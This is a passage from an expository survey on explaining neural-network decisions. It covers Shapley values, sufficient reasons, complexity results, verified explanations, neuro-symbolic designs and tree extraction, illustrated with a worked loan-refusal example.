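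For signs that people cannot see, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a test that uses a whole dataset to accept or reject a suspected shortcut. Somebody still has to decide whether the sign is spurious, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that this takes expertise in the subject. A heat map can show that a network relied on a hospital tag, but the user has to know that the tag has nothing to do with the age of a bone.

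## Ways to define and find the main inputs behind a decision

A heat map displays *attributions*, which are scores for how much each input or internal part contributed to an output. Researchers have also defined other ways to measure how much an input matters. The four measures below depend only on which decisions a system gives for which inputs, so they apply equally to written rules and networks. That makes them a good test of whether a decision having a main cause depends on the type of system.

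### Four measures for one refusal

The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with at least three of five adverse facts. The applicant has been in the same job for years, but the other four facts count against him: arrears, low income, high debt and a recent move.

One common attribution is the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It requires a baseline, here an application with no adverse facts. Someone enters the applicant's real facts one at a time, and the fact that turns an acceptance into a refusal gets the credit. A fact's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

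$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n facts, and S is any set of facts without fact i. v(S) is 1 if the system refuses when only the facts in S have their real values, and 0 if it accepts. For this applicant, setting a third fact to its real value always changes the decision from accept to refuse. Each fact comes third in 6 of the 24 orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4.

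A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take. Any three of the four adverse facts are a sufficient reason, because the score cannot fall below 3 while they remain true. No two are enough, so there are four smallest sufficient reasons, each with three facts.

The third measure is the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Here that means removing any two of the four adverse facts, which can be done in six ways. The last measure is responsibility, as defined by Chockler and Halpern, which is again 1/2 for each of the four facts.

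None of the four measures singles out a fact, which is correct because the lender treats the facts alike. Now suppose the lender raises the weight of arrears to 3 but leaves the other weights at 1 and the threshold at 3. The same applicant then scores 6.

| Measure | All weights 1 | Arrears 3, other weights 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/4 for each fact | 3/4 for arrears, 1/12 for each other fact |
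| Smallest sufficient reason | any three of the four facts | arrears alone |
| Smallest change | any two facts (six ways) | arrears and one other fact (three ways) |
| Responsibility | 1/2 for each fact | 1/2 for each fact |

Arrears now change the decision in every order except those where they come last, and they are enough on their own for a refusal. Three of the measures therefore distinguish arrears from the other facts. Responsibility does not, because every fact still belongs to a pair that would reverse the decision if both were changed.

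The measures also suit different questions. "Because you are in arrears" is a short and true explanation, but it might mislead the applicant into thinking he could get the loan by paying off what he owes. The other three facts would still add up to 3, so he would still be refused. To find out what to do, he needs the smallest change rather than the smallest sufficient reason.

The two policies use the same type of model with different weights. The lender could also write either policy as rules. The equal weights need ten rules, as before. The unequal weights need five, one for arrears and one for each set of three among the other four facts. The weighted and rule-based versions of a policy refuse the same people, so every measure gives the same result for both. Whether a decision has a main cause therefore depends on the function, meaning which inputs lead to which decisions, and not only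 on the type of model that computes it. The type of model can still affect how hard that cause is to find.

### What a single score leaves out

Shapley values are harder to interpret when the effect of one fact depends on another. Suppose one lender refuses only people who are in arrears *and* have a low income, while another refuses anyone who is in arrears *or* has a low income. Both refuse an applicant who is in arrears and has a low income. If her two facts are added one at a time, the first lender's decision changes when the second fact is added, and the other lender's changes when the first is added. Each fact comes first in half of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2 at both lenders. Yet if the applicant cleared her arrears, the first lender would accept her and the other would not.

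The scores also depend on the baseline. The debt adviser's client had arrears, a low income and high debt, and the lender had accepted his brother, who had the same income and debt but no arrears. If the baseline is an application with none of these adverse facts, each fact gets 1/3. If the baseline is the brother's application, the arrears get 1 and the other two facts get 0. The baseline thus has the same role as a contrast case, so a lender that uses one baseline for everybody chooses the contrast before knowing what anyone will ask.

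Correlated inputs create another ambiguity. Suppose two credit agencies each report whether an applicant has missed a payment. Their reports always agree, and half of all applicants have missed a payment. The lender's system refuses whenever the first agency reports a missed payment and ignores the second agency. The lender uses the average over past applicants as its baseline, rather than a single application, and the refusal rate for those applicants is 1/2. For an applicant with a missed payment, the scores for the two reports must therefore add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

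*Interventional* Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. If we know only the second agency's report, the expected refusal rate stays at 1/2, so the second report gets 0 and the first gets 1/2. *Conditional* Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs from past applicants who match the known ones. Anyone with a missed payment on the second report also has one on the first, so the second report alone raises the expected refusal rate to 1. Each report then gets 1/4.

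If the question is what made the system refuse, the interventional answer is the right one, for the reason Janzing and colleagues gave: changing the second report would not change the output. But calculating it requires entering applications on which the agencies disagree, which the system has never processed before. We may learn little about how a network treats real people from its output for such an application. The conditional version avoids unrealistic applications, but assigns importance to an input that the system ignores.

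*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single inputs can fail even for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. For the lender that requires both arrears and a low income, a single score for the pair would at least show that the two facts count only together. However, a person or a training procedure has to choose the groups.

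### When scores do no better than guessing

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can fail completely for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to an input on the way from the baseline to the real value.

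Suppose a network gives each applicant an approval score that depends only on income. An applicant who earns £20,000 gets 0.2, and the baseline applicant, who earns £30,000, gets 0.5. By completeness, the attribution for income must be 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. In one such network, the score might rise steadily between the two incomes, while in another it might fall until £22,000 and then climb to 0.5. The attribution is the same for both, but a pay rise of £1,000 would raise the applicant's score in the first network and lower it in the second.

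The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user has to decide from the attributions alone which of two ways a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether its output rises or falls with income. Take the user's chance of being right for the least favourable model of the first kind, and add the same chance for the second kind. The sum is at most 1, which the user could also achieve by tossing a coin. This holds under two conditions:

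- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere.

Ordinary neural networks with numerical inputs satisfy both conditions, but the lender with five yes-or-no facts does not, because there is no value between yes and no. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, though the two lenders with "and" and "or" show that even yes-or-no facts can cause a similar confusion. *Sum-of-Parts* treats this theorem as requiring complex functions made of many linear pieces, and contrasts them with its own simple functions. That seems to overstate the difference, since two pieces outside the neighbourhood are enough.

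The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work for the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods that use only the network's behaviour near the example did better on some tabular datasets, but were also about as good as guessing on images.

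They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs. A lender that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can enter a higher income and run the model again. Attributions are still correct, since the score of −0.3 accurately describes the difference from the baseline. But changing the input with the largest score may not be what would make a difference to the applicant.

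### How hard it is to find the smallest reason

Bennetot and colleagues' claim that selection is "less straight-forward" for networks becomes precise if we ask how much computation it takes. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this approach to test popular beliefs about which models are easy to interpret. They compared three classes of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs:

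- *Perceptrons* are networks without hidden units, such as the lender that adds up points.
- *Multilayer perceptrons* are networks with hidden layers.
- *Free binary decision diagrams* include decision trees, which are charts of tests that each lead to another test or to a decision. In a diagram, branches may also rejoin, but no path tests the same fact twice.

The table shows how hard four tasks are for each class.

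| Task | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Networks with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check whether a given set of facts is sufficient | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count the accepted inputs when some facts are fixed | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

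*Polynomial time* means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is usually manageable. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the problem grows. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems, such as finding a network's smallest sufficient reason, are probably harder still. A program has to search through sets of facts and, for each set, through the possible values of all the other facts. #P-complete problems require counting solutions instead of finding one, and most researchers believe they are even harder.

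The first four tasks are harder for networks with hidden layers than for decision diagrams. This result is the best formal support so far for Bennetot and colleagues' conclusion, although it does not concern spurious correlations.

But the perceptron is also a neural network, and finding its smallest sufficient reason, the task closest to selection, is easier than finding a decision tree's. A program ranks the facts by how strongly each pushes towards the actual decision, then keeps facts from the top of the list until the decision would stay the same even if all the others took their least favourable values. If arrears have a weight of 3, the program can stop after one fact. A decision tree has no such ranking because a fact's importance depends on the branch, and the problem is NP-complete even for trees.

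The order is reversed when the task is to count how many combinations of the unknown facts lead to the same decision. Suppose we know only that an applicant is in arrears and has a low income. Under equal weights, the lender refuses seven of the eight combinations of the other three facts, all except the one with no further adverse fact. If all eight are equally likely, the probability of refusal given the two known facts is 87.5%. Some methods accept such *probabilistic* sufficient reasons because they can be shorter than reasons that guarantee the decision. Exact counting is easy for diagrams and hard for perceptrons, although Barceló and colleagues showed that perceptron counts can be approximated efficiently. They concluded that neither class is more interpretable than the other in general.

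Written rules can also be hard to explain. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who matches at least one rule in a long list, and rules can require either the presence or the absence of a fact. Checking whether a refusal is certain before any facts are known means checking whether the list refuses every possible applicant, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues proved several of their results about networks by showing that a network can imitate any logical formula, so some of the difficulty of explaining networks comes from the difficulty of analyzing logical formulas.

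They also showed that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, if the weights have limited precision and a further assumption about complexity classes holds.

All these results describe the worst case as the number of inputs grows, and none of the four tasks is hard for the lender's 32 possible applications. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that computational difficulty is the same as difficulty for people.

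### Unnecessary tests in decision trees

A decision tree might seem to give a selective explanation for free, because the path to a decision usually tests only some of the facts. But the path can include tests that make no difference. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who is in arrears, or who has both a low income and high debt, and uses this tree:

1. Does the applicant have a low income? If not, go to test 3.
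2. Does the applicant have high debt? If so, refuse.
3. Is the applicant in arrears? If so, refuse. Otherwise, accept.

An applicant with a low income, little debt and some arrears goes through all three tests, and the lender refuses her. Her arrears alone are sufficient, since every route through the tree leads to a refusal for someone in arrears. The full path suggests that her low income and little debt were also reasons, though having little debt would be an absurd reason to refuse someone a loan.

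*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) examines this redundancy in theory and practice, and describes several ways to compute explanations without it. One is to traverse the tree. For the applicant above, a program can drop a test from the explanation and look for a path to "accept" that is consistent with the remaining facts. If no such path exists, the test was unnecessary.

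A program can quickly remove unnecessary facts from a decision tree's path, because checking whether a set of facts is sufficient takes only polynomial time for a tree. The resulting reason contains no unnecessary facts, but there may be a smaller reason made of different facts. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete. Trees therefore have an advantage over networks with hidden layers, but only after a program has removed the unnecessary facts from the path.

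### Proving that a reason is sufficient

Programs that explain networks can also start with all the inputs and remove them one at a time. After each removal, a *verifier* tries to prove that the decision would stay the same whatever values the removed inputs took. If the proof fails, the program puts the latest input back into the explanation.

The result depends on the order in which the program tries to remove facts. Suppose arrears have a weight of 3, and the program tries to remove them first. The other three facts are still sufficient, so it leaves arrears out. It can't then remove any of those three, so it gives low income, high debt and a recent move as the reason, although arrears alone would have been enough. With the ten written rules, the order similarly determined which facts the applicant heard about.

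De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured this effect on a small network that recognises traffic signs. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with one order and 352 with another. They also timed the procedure on larger networks that classify handwritten digits (784 pixels) or small photographs (1,024 pixels). The table gives averages for a standard explanation, which includes every pixel that the verifier could not clear.

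| Hidden units | Images | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | digits | 71 | 21 seconds |
| about 25,000 | digits | 248 | 45 minutes |
| about 230,000 | digits | 452 | 4 hours |
| about 230,000 | photographs | 731 | 7 hours |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers let pixels vary by different amounts and the last two rows are averages over only three images. The guarantee is also weaker than for the lender, because it covers only small changes in the brightness of the other pixels (at most a quarter of the full range for digits and about 6% for photographs) rather than every possible value.

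For the two larger networks, every pixel was in the standard explanation only because the verifier had run out of time. The count of 731 pixels may therefore reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's behaviour. To address this, De Palma and colleagues sort the pixels into three groups: those the verifier has cleared, those it has found can be changed to alter the decision, and those it could not settle. For the photographs, this method cut the time to just under two hours and found decisive changes for 467 of the 733 pixels that remained. This result is more informative, but it is still very far from identifying one or two causes.

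*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the proofs by merging hidden units that behave alike and using a range of possible values for each merged unit. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the simplified network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the average explanation had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. The method still took almost three hours per image on a large road sign network.

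The same work shows why a proof can be worth the extra time. Two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, look for sufficient reasons by testing samples of altered inputs. On digits, only 25% of the explanations from Anchors and 22% of those from SIS were sufficient. On photographs, the figures were 3% and 0%. A lender that used such a method could tell an applicant that two facts settled the decision, even though changing a third would have reversed it.

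### Building networks that are easier to explain

Another option is to change the network. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks made of many small ones, each of which reads a single input. The model adds up their outputs, so the adding lender is a very simple example. Each small network can respond to its input in a complicated way, but no input can change another's contribution.

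This restriction makes the perceptron's ranking method possible again. For each input, a verifier estimates how far a change in that input alone could push the total towards the opposite decision. The program ranks the inputs by this amount, then searches for the fewest top-ranked inputs it has to keep. It halves the search range each time, so it needs only about ten further proofs for a thousand inputs. For an ordinary network, finding a reason with no unnecessary inputs takes about one proof per input, and finding the smallest reason can take exponentially many.

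People usually interpret additive models by looking at a graph of each input's contribution, but these graphs can mislead them. In an example from a credit dataset, the graphs suggest that one input is enough to settle a positive decision, although a small change in either of two others could reverse it. The main limitation of additive models is that they cannot represent some interactions. For example, a lender could not use one to count a recent move against people with new jobs and in favour of everyone else.

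Bassan, Eliav and Gur (*Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, 2025) instead train an ordinary network to give a short reason along with each decision. They had proved that, for networks with hidden layers, even finding a sufficient reason reasonably close in size to the smallest is computationally hard. Their network has a second output, which marks the inputs that supposedly suffice. During training, the program keeps the marked inputs, changes the others and runs the network again. It penalises the network if the decision changes, and for every input it marks.

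On digits, the trained network marked 1.4% of the pixels on average, or about 11 of 784. In 99.3% of cases, an attempt to reverse the decision by altering the other pixels failed, and the network was slightly more accurate than one trained in the usual way. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it marked only 0.5% of the input, but the decision stayed the same in just 80.9% of cases and accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. Film reviews needed much longer reasons, with 29% of the words marked if the program replaced the rest with a blank token and 50% if it replaced them with random words. Producing each reason took a small fraction of a second.

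These percentages come from tests, not proofs, and the two can give very different results. On digits, the reasons that Anchors gave passed the same kind of test 97.5% of the time, but *Explaining, Fast and Slow* could confirm only 25% of them with proofs. The two evaluations used different networks and allowed different changes to the inputs, so the gap does not measure the test's error, but it is a good reason not to treat 99.3% as a guarantee. Whether a reason counts as sufficient also depends on which changes to the other inputs are allowed. When the program set the other pixels to black instead, the success rate for Anchors fell to 16%.

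Another limitation of training is that it yields short reasons only for the new network's decisions. If an applicant asks about last month's refusal, the lender cannot explain it by training a replacement for the network it used.

### Whether networks rely on only a few combinations

The results so far suggest that short explanations of trained networks are hard to find. But *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, claims that well-trained networks depend on only a few of the vast number of possible combinations of inputs.

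The *interaction* of a group of inputs is the part of its effect that no smaller group within it accounts for. In the notation used for Shapley values, with v(S) as the output when only the inputs in S have their real values, it is:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

Interactions distinguish the "and" lender from the "or" lender, even though the two policies have identical Shapley values. For the "and" lender, arrears and low income together have an interaction of 1, and neither has any effect alone. For the "or" lender, each fact has an interaction of 1 by itself, and the pair has an interaction of −1, which corrects for counting the refusal twice.

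A set of n inputs can form 2ⁿ groups. Ren, Zhang and colleagues call an interaction *salient* if its strength is more than 5% of the strongest one. In networks trained for various tasks, they found that only a few interactions were salient and the rest were close to zero. If this holds widely, a network's decision has a fairly short description, and people could explain it by selecting from the salient interactions. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) later follows how interactions develop while an image network learns.

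However, a decision can have few interactions and still have no main cause. For the applicant with four adverse facts and equal weights, only five of the 16 possible groups have an interaction. The interaction is 1 for each group of three facts and −3 for all four together. All four facts play the same role, so none stands out. With a weight of 3 for arrears, there are three interactions: 1 for arrears alone, 1 for the other three facts together, and −1 for all four. Arrears then stand out, as they did on most of the other measures.

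"Few" also means few compared with the 2ⁿ possible interactions among n inputs. Fifty salient interactions among twelve inputs would be about 1% of the 4,096 possible ones, but far too many to list in a letter to an applicant. The weak interactions may matter as well. If 1,000 of them each had 4% of the strength of the strongest interaction and all moved the output in the same direction, their combined effect would be 40 times that of the strongest. So besides counting the salient interactions, one has to check that they reproduce the network's output without the rest.

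Finding these combinations also takes a lot of computation. A direct calculation requires one run of the network for every group of inputs, which is 1,024 runs for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by treating patches of an image as single inputs, but the choice of patches affects which combinations they can find. They also have to choose a value to represent a missing input, which raises the same problem as the baseline for Shapley values.

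A sparse list of interactions is consistent with the explanations that contain hundreds of pixels. Interactions describe what happens when inputs are either present or replaced by a fixed value. A verified sufficient reason must hold for every allowed value of the other inputs, which is a much stricter requirement and can take many more pixels to meet.

The name "symbolic concepts" is also doubtful for salient interactions. A symbol in Smolensky's sense is something that a program operates on. The adding lender's interactions include one of −3 for four facts together, but the lender only adds up points and compares the total with 3, so no part of it represents that combination. Interactions describe which inputs lead to which outputs, and a network can have a short description of this kind even if nothing inside it corresponds to the individual interactions.

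## Adding rules, concepts and knowledge bases to networks

If nothing inside a network corresponds to the reasons an explanation should name, developers can try to build those reasons in. Bennetot and colleagues proposed this in the same paper as their claim about selection. They started from a design by Derek Doran, Sarah Schulz and Tarek Besold, in which a network gives the answer and a separate program, the *reasoner*, explains it. The reasoner takes the features the network has detected, looks them up in a knowledge base supplied by a person, and writes out a line of reasoning from them to the answer.

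Suppose a lender's network detects arrears and a recent move in an application letter, and refuses the applicant because of the move. The knowledge base is the lender's manual, which lists arrears as a ground for refusal but doesn't list a recent move. The reasoner will then report that the applicant was refused because of the arrears. Bennetot and colleagues objected that nothing in such a design connects the knowledge base to the network, so the explanation describes what the network should have learned rather than what it learned.

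### Four ways to combine a network and a knowledge base

They classified designs by where the knowledge comes from and by what gives the final answer. For the lender, the four combinations work like this:

- **Outside knowledge, answer from the network.** This is the design above. It doesn't explain the network, but it can expose a mistake. If an applicant's only adverse fact is a recent move, the manual contains no ground for refusing her, so the lender can see that something is wrong.
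- **Outside knowledge, answer from the reasoner.** The explanation now fits the answer, because the manual's rules produced it. But the network only detects features, so the explanation neither describes nor tests how the network would have judged the applicant.
- **Knowledge from the network, answer from the reasoner.** A program extracts what the network has learned, such as "recent movers default", and the reasoner applies it. The explanation cites the move, which reveals the bias. This is the combination that Bennetot and colleagues chose.
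- **Knowledge from the network, answer from the network.** The extracted rule may describe the network well in general, but the network may have refused this particular applicant for some other reason.

This combination guarantees that the explanation matches the reasoner, but the explanation explains the network only as far as the program extracted the network's knowledge correctly.

### Two losses for a captioning system

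The proposed design uses two networks. A program extracts knowledge from the first and uses it to constrain the training of the second, for example by changing its *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Bennetot and colleagues described how this would work for the captioning system that writes "senior" whenever it detects a park bench.

The program first lists caption words that occur in similar contexts and are therefore easy to confuse. One list might contain "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior". For the words on each list, the second network has two extra losses, adapted from work by Kaylee Burns and colleagues on gender bias in captions.

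The *confusion loss* uses a copy of the photograph in which a mask hides the person. Nothing relevant is left to go on, so the network should give every word on the list the same probability:

$$C = \sum_{b \in B}\left(p(b \mid I') - \frac{1}{J}\right)^2$$

Here B is the list, J is the number of words on it, I′ is the masked photograph and p(b | I′) is the probability the network gives word b. Suppose the bench is still visible, and the network gives "senior" a probability of 0.7 and the other three words 0.1 each. The loss is 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27. If all four words had a probability of 0.25, the loss would be 0. Training therefore discourages the network from choosing a word because of the bench.

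The *confidence loss* uses the full photograph, I, and compares the probability of the correct word, c, with that of the others:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{b \in B,\, b \neq c} p(b \mid I)}{p(c \mid I) + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If the correct word is "man", the loss is about 4 when the network gives "man" 0.2 and the other three words 0.8 in total, and about 0.25 when those values are swapped. The total loss is a weighted sum of the confusion loss, the confidence loss and the usual loss for all other words.

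The confusion loss doesn't quite fit its purpose, which is to make the system fall back on "person" when a photograph doesn't show which of the four words is right. The loss is lowest when the four words share all the probability, which leaves none for "person". The reasoner would have to treat a tie between the four as meaning "person".

A larger problem is that the system's explanations would list alternatives to a decision without naming any cause of it. In the paper's example, the explanation is that the system recognises a person, that a person can be a man, a teenager, a boy or a senior, and that the system has high confidence that this one is a man. Someone who asks why it wrote "man" rather than "senior" learns which alternatives it considered, but not what in the photograph ruled them out.

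The design also relies on people for the causal knowledge, such as the fact that benches are irrelevant to age. Somebody has to mark which part of each photograph counts as evidence, and the losses then enforce that judgement. The word list comes from the captions, so two networks trained on the same captions would get the same list even if only one of them relied on benches. Bennetot and colleagues did not test the design, so there is no evidence on how well it would work.

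### Recognising buildings by their parts

Members of the group later built and tested related systems. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) describes one called EXPLANet, which identifies the architectural style of a façade. Only Díaz-Rodríguez worked on both this paper and the 2019 one. The data are 1,092 photographs of Gothic, Renaissance, Baroque and Hispanic-Muslim buildings, in which art experts marked 4,583 elements of 14 kinds, such as pointed arches and twisted columns. One network, the detector, finds these elements, and a small second network, the classifier, uses them to choose the style.

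The knowledge base is a graph in which art historians linked each element to the styles it is typical of. This knowledge comes from outside, which the 2019 paper had argued against, but it constrains training as that paper proposed. After each round of training, a program calculates SHAP values, which measure how much each detected element contributed to the score for the correct style. For example, a horseshoe arch might raise the Gothic score of a Gothic façade by 0.3, although the graph links horseshoe arches only to Hispanic-Muslim buildings. In the simplest version, the program responds to this conflict by multiplying the detector's loss for that arch by 1.3. Other versions apply the largest penalty in a photograph to all its elements, or make penalties grow exponentially.

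The table shows the results for one of two detectors. The last column gives the number of links between elements and styles, per photograph, where the SHAP values disagree with the experts' graph.

| Penalty during training | Accuracy | Disagreements with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| Linear, for each element | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| Exponential, for each element | 88.6% | 1.16 |
| Linear, for the whole photograph | 87.2% | 0.55 |
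| Exponential, for the whole photograph | 88.6% | 1.09 |

The linear penalties brought the system closer to the experts, while the exponential ones moved it further away. The accuracies hardly differ, since the test set was a fifth of the photographs and one percentage point is only about two test photographs.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues use the last column as a measure of interpretability, but it measures agreement with experts. If a system classified a building as Gothic because of a horseshoe arch, an explanation that named the arch would be clear and true, and would show a developer what to fix. But it would score worse on this measure than an explanation that experts agreed with.

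The graph could not replace training. A program that only added up the detected elements typical of each style was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 90.4% for EXPLANet with its better detector. One likely reason is that the graph doesn't indicate whether rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes are more typical of Renaissance or Baroque. The two styles share these elements, which make up 43% of all the marked elements.

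### Deciding through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* is a network that first predicts a set of concepts with human names, then makes its decision using only those concepts. *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system. A detector marks the architectural elements in a photograph, and a program converts its output into a list of ones and zeros showing whether each kind is present. The classifier gives each element a weight for each style, adds up the weights of the elements present and chooses the style with the highest total.

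This classifier, a logistic regression, works almost exactly like the lender that adds up points, and its named inputs make it just as readable. The 2019 paper considered letting a reasoner decide from detected features, but warned that this would waste some of the network's ability. The 2022 results show how much this approach reduced accuracy on façades and on PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs of objects with labelled parts.

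| System | Façades | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|
| Greybox XAI | 94.0% | 88.3% |
| EXPLANet | 90.4% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-101, an ordinary image network | 95.7% | 90.1% |
| DeiT-B, a newer kind of image network | 96.5% | 90.9% |

Deciding through named parts therefore lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It had seemed to improve accuracy in 2021, when EXPLANet beat a ResNet-101 that scored only 84.9% on façades. That earlier advantage may have arisen because ResNet-101 was poorly trained, although the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, since the 2022 paper describes a larger set of about 1,500 façades. The Greybox classifier reached 97.7% when it was given the elements that people had marked instead of the detected ones, so most of its errors probably come from the detector.

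Named parts and simple weights make it easy to identify why a system chose one answer over another. Suppose the detector finds a rounded arch, a lintelled doorway and a porthole. Their weights for Baroque are 0.13, 0.07 and 0.10, which add up to 0.30. Their weights for Renaissance are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to 0.06. The system answers "Baroque", and the rounded arch accounts for half of the lead over Renaissance (0.12 of 0.24). A program could therefore name the rounded arch as the main reason for choosing Baroque rather than Renaissance, without a person rating the importance of each part.

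This reason correctly explains the output, but an art historian would probably not accept it, because all three elements are typical of both styles. Bennetot and colleagues nevertheless report that the links in their classifier match the experts' graph perfectly. Their comparison counts any weight above zero as a link, so the rounded arch's weight of 0.01 for Renaissance counts as much as its 0.13 for Baroque.

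The system's explanations also list only the elements that are present. The largest positive weight for Renaissance is 0.14, for a serliana (a three-part opening with an arch in the middle), while an ogee arch has a weight of −0.38. So the lack of an ogee arch may matter more to a "Renaissance" verdict than anything the explanation mentions.

### What the names may hide

One objection to concept bottlenecks is *leakage*, where the concept scores carry information their names don't suggest. Suppose a lender wants a network to ignore whether applicants have recently moved house, so it makes the network decide only from scores for arrears, income and debt. If the lender trains the whole network together on past loans, the network could learn to give applicants in arrears an arrears score of 0.90 if they haven't moved and 0.91 if they have. The later layers could then use that difference to refuse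 movers. An explanation would cite the arrears score of 0.91 without showing that the move led to the refusal.

In EXPLANet, the detector can still pass on some hidden clues about the style, because the classifier receives the detector's confidence, added up over all the elements of each kind. In one photograph, rounded arches have a total of 1.35, which could mean two fairly certain arches or several doubtful ones. Greybox XAI passes on only a one or a zero for each kind of element. It also trains the detector separately to find the elements people marked, so training does not reward the detector for passing on clues about the style. The drawback is that the ones and zeros leave out how many arches there are, how large they are and where they are.

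Yes-or-no concepts still leave the detector unexplained. Bennetot and colleagues acknowledge that their system can explain why certain elements led to a style, but not why it detected those elements. In one of their examples, the detector reports several elements that are not on the façade, and the classifier chooses the wrong style. The explanation accurately describes the classifier's calculation, but it includes elements that the building doesn't have.

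A mistake is at least easier to challenge when the system names it. The system can show where in the photograph it detected an arch, so a viewer can see that no arch is there. Likewise, an applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of arrears can show that she has none, even if she never finds out what caused the network's error.

### Turning a network into a tree

Concept bottlenecks must be in place before training. For an existing network, researchers can instead try to extract rules or a decision tree that behaves the same way. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extract symbolic knowledge from trained networks, 71 build it into training and 123 combine networks and symbols in hybrid systems. Rules and trees are the most common form of explanation.

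An extracted decision tree often cannot be both exact and short. If a lender refuses anyone with at least three of five adverse facts, a tree that copies this policy exactly has 20 endpoints and checks three to five facts before each decision. If the lender instead refuses anyone with at least ten of twenty adverse facts, an exact tree needs 352,716 endpoints, and every path checks at least ten facts.

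A shorter tree can only approximate the policy. One such tree uses only arrears, income and debt, and results in a refusal if at least two of the three count against the applicant. It gives the same decision as the original sum for 26 of the 32 possible applications. But even when the decisions match, the tree can give the wrong reason. An applicant with arrears, a low income and a recent move is refused under both, and the tree shows arrears and low income as the reason. Those two facts add up to only 2 points, so the lender would have accepted him if he hadn't moved. A developer checking the tree for bias against recent movers would find none, because the tree doesn't use that fact.

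A tree's agreement with the network is thus only indirect evidence that the tree's explanations are faithful. Stan and colleagues recommend reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy, and they list measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an unsolved problem. They also found that evaluation methods vary widely and that few studies test explanations on people. The popularity of rules and trees is therefore weak evidence that they explain networks well.

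Wagner (2022), in *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, tried tree extraction on three increasingly difficult sets of images: handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs. He trained *soft decision trees* to imitate a network. In a soft tree, each test is a weighted sum of all the pixels that gives a probability for each branch. His trees had four levels and at most 16 endpoints, few enough to draw on a page. But each test is itself a sum of hundreds of inputs, with no name like "arrears". The limitations he found in this and another method led him to develop a different approach that links a network's concepts to logical statements users can query and constrain.

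In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) aim to build trees that preserve what the network does. For each input, their method follows the activations from layer to layer and turns them into a path. It then merges the paths for many inputs into one tree. They built a prototype to show that this can work. The tree has to change whenever further training changes the weights, so a lender that regularly updates its network would have to update the tree as well.

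Contrasts are easy to find in a decision tree, but people can understand the tree's tests only if the tests have names. They may have names if the network's inputs are five labelled facts, but usually not if the inputs are pixels.

### Explaining the rules first and the network second

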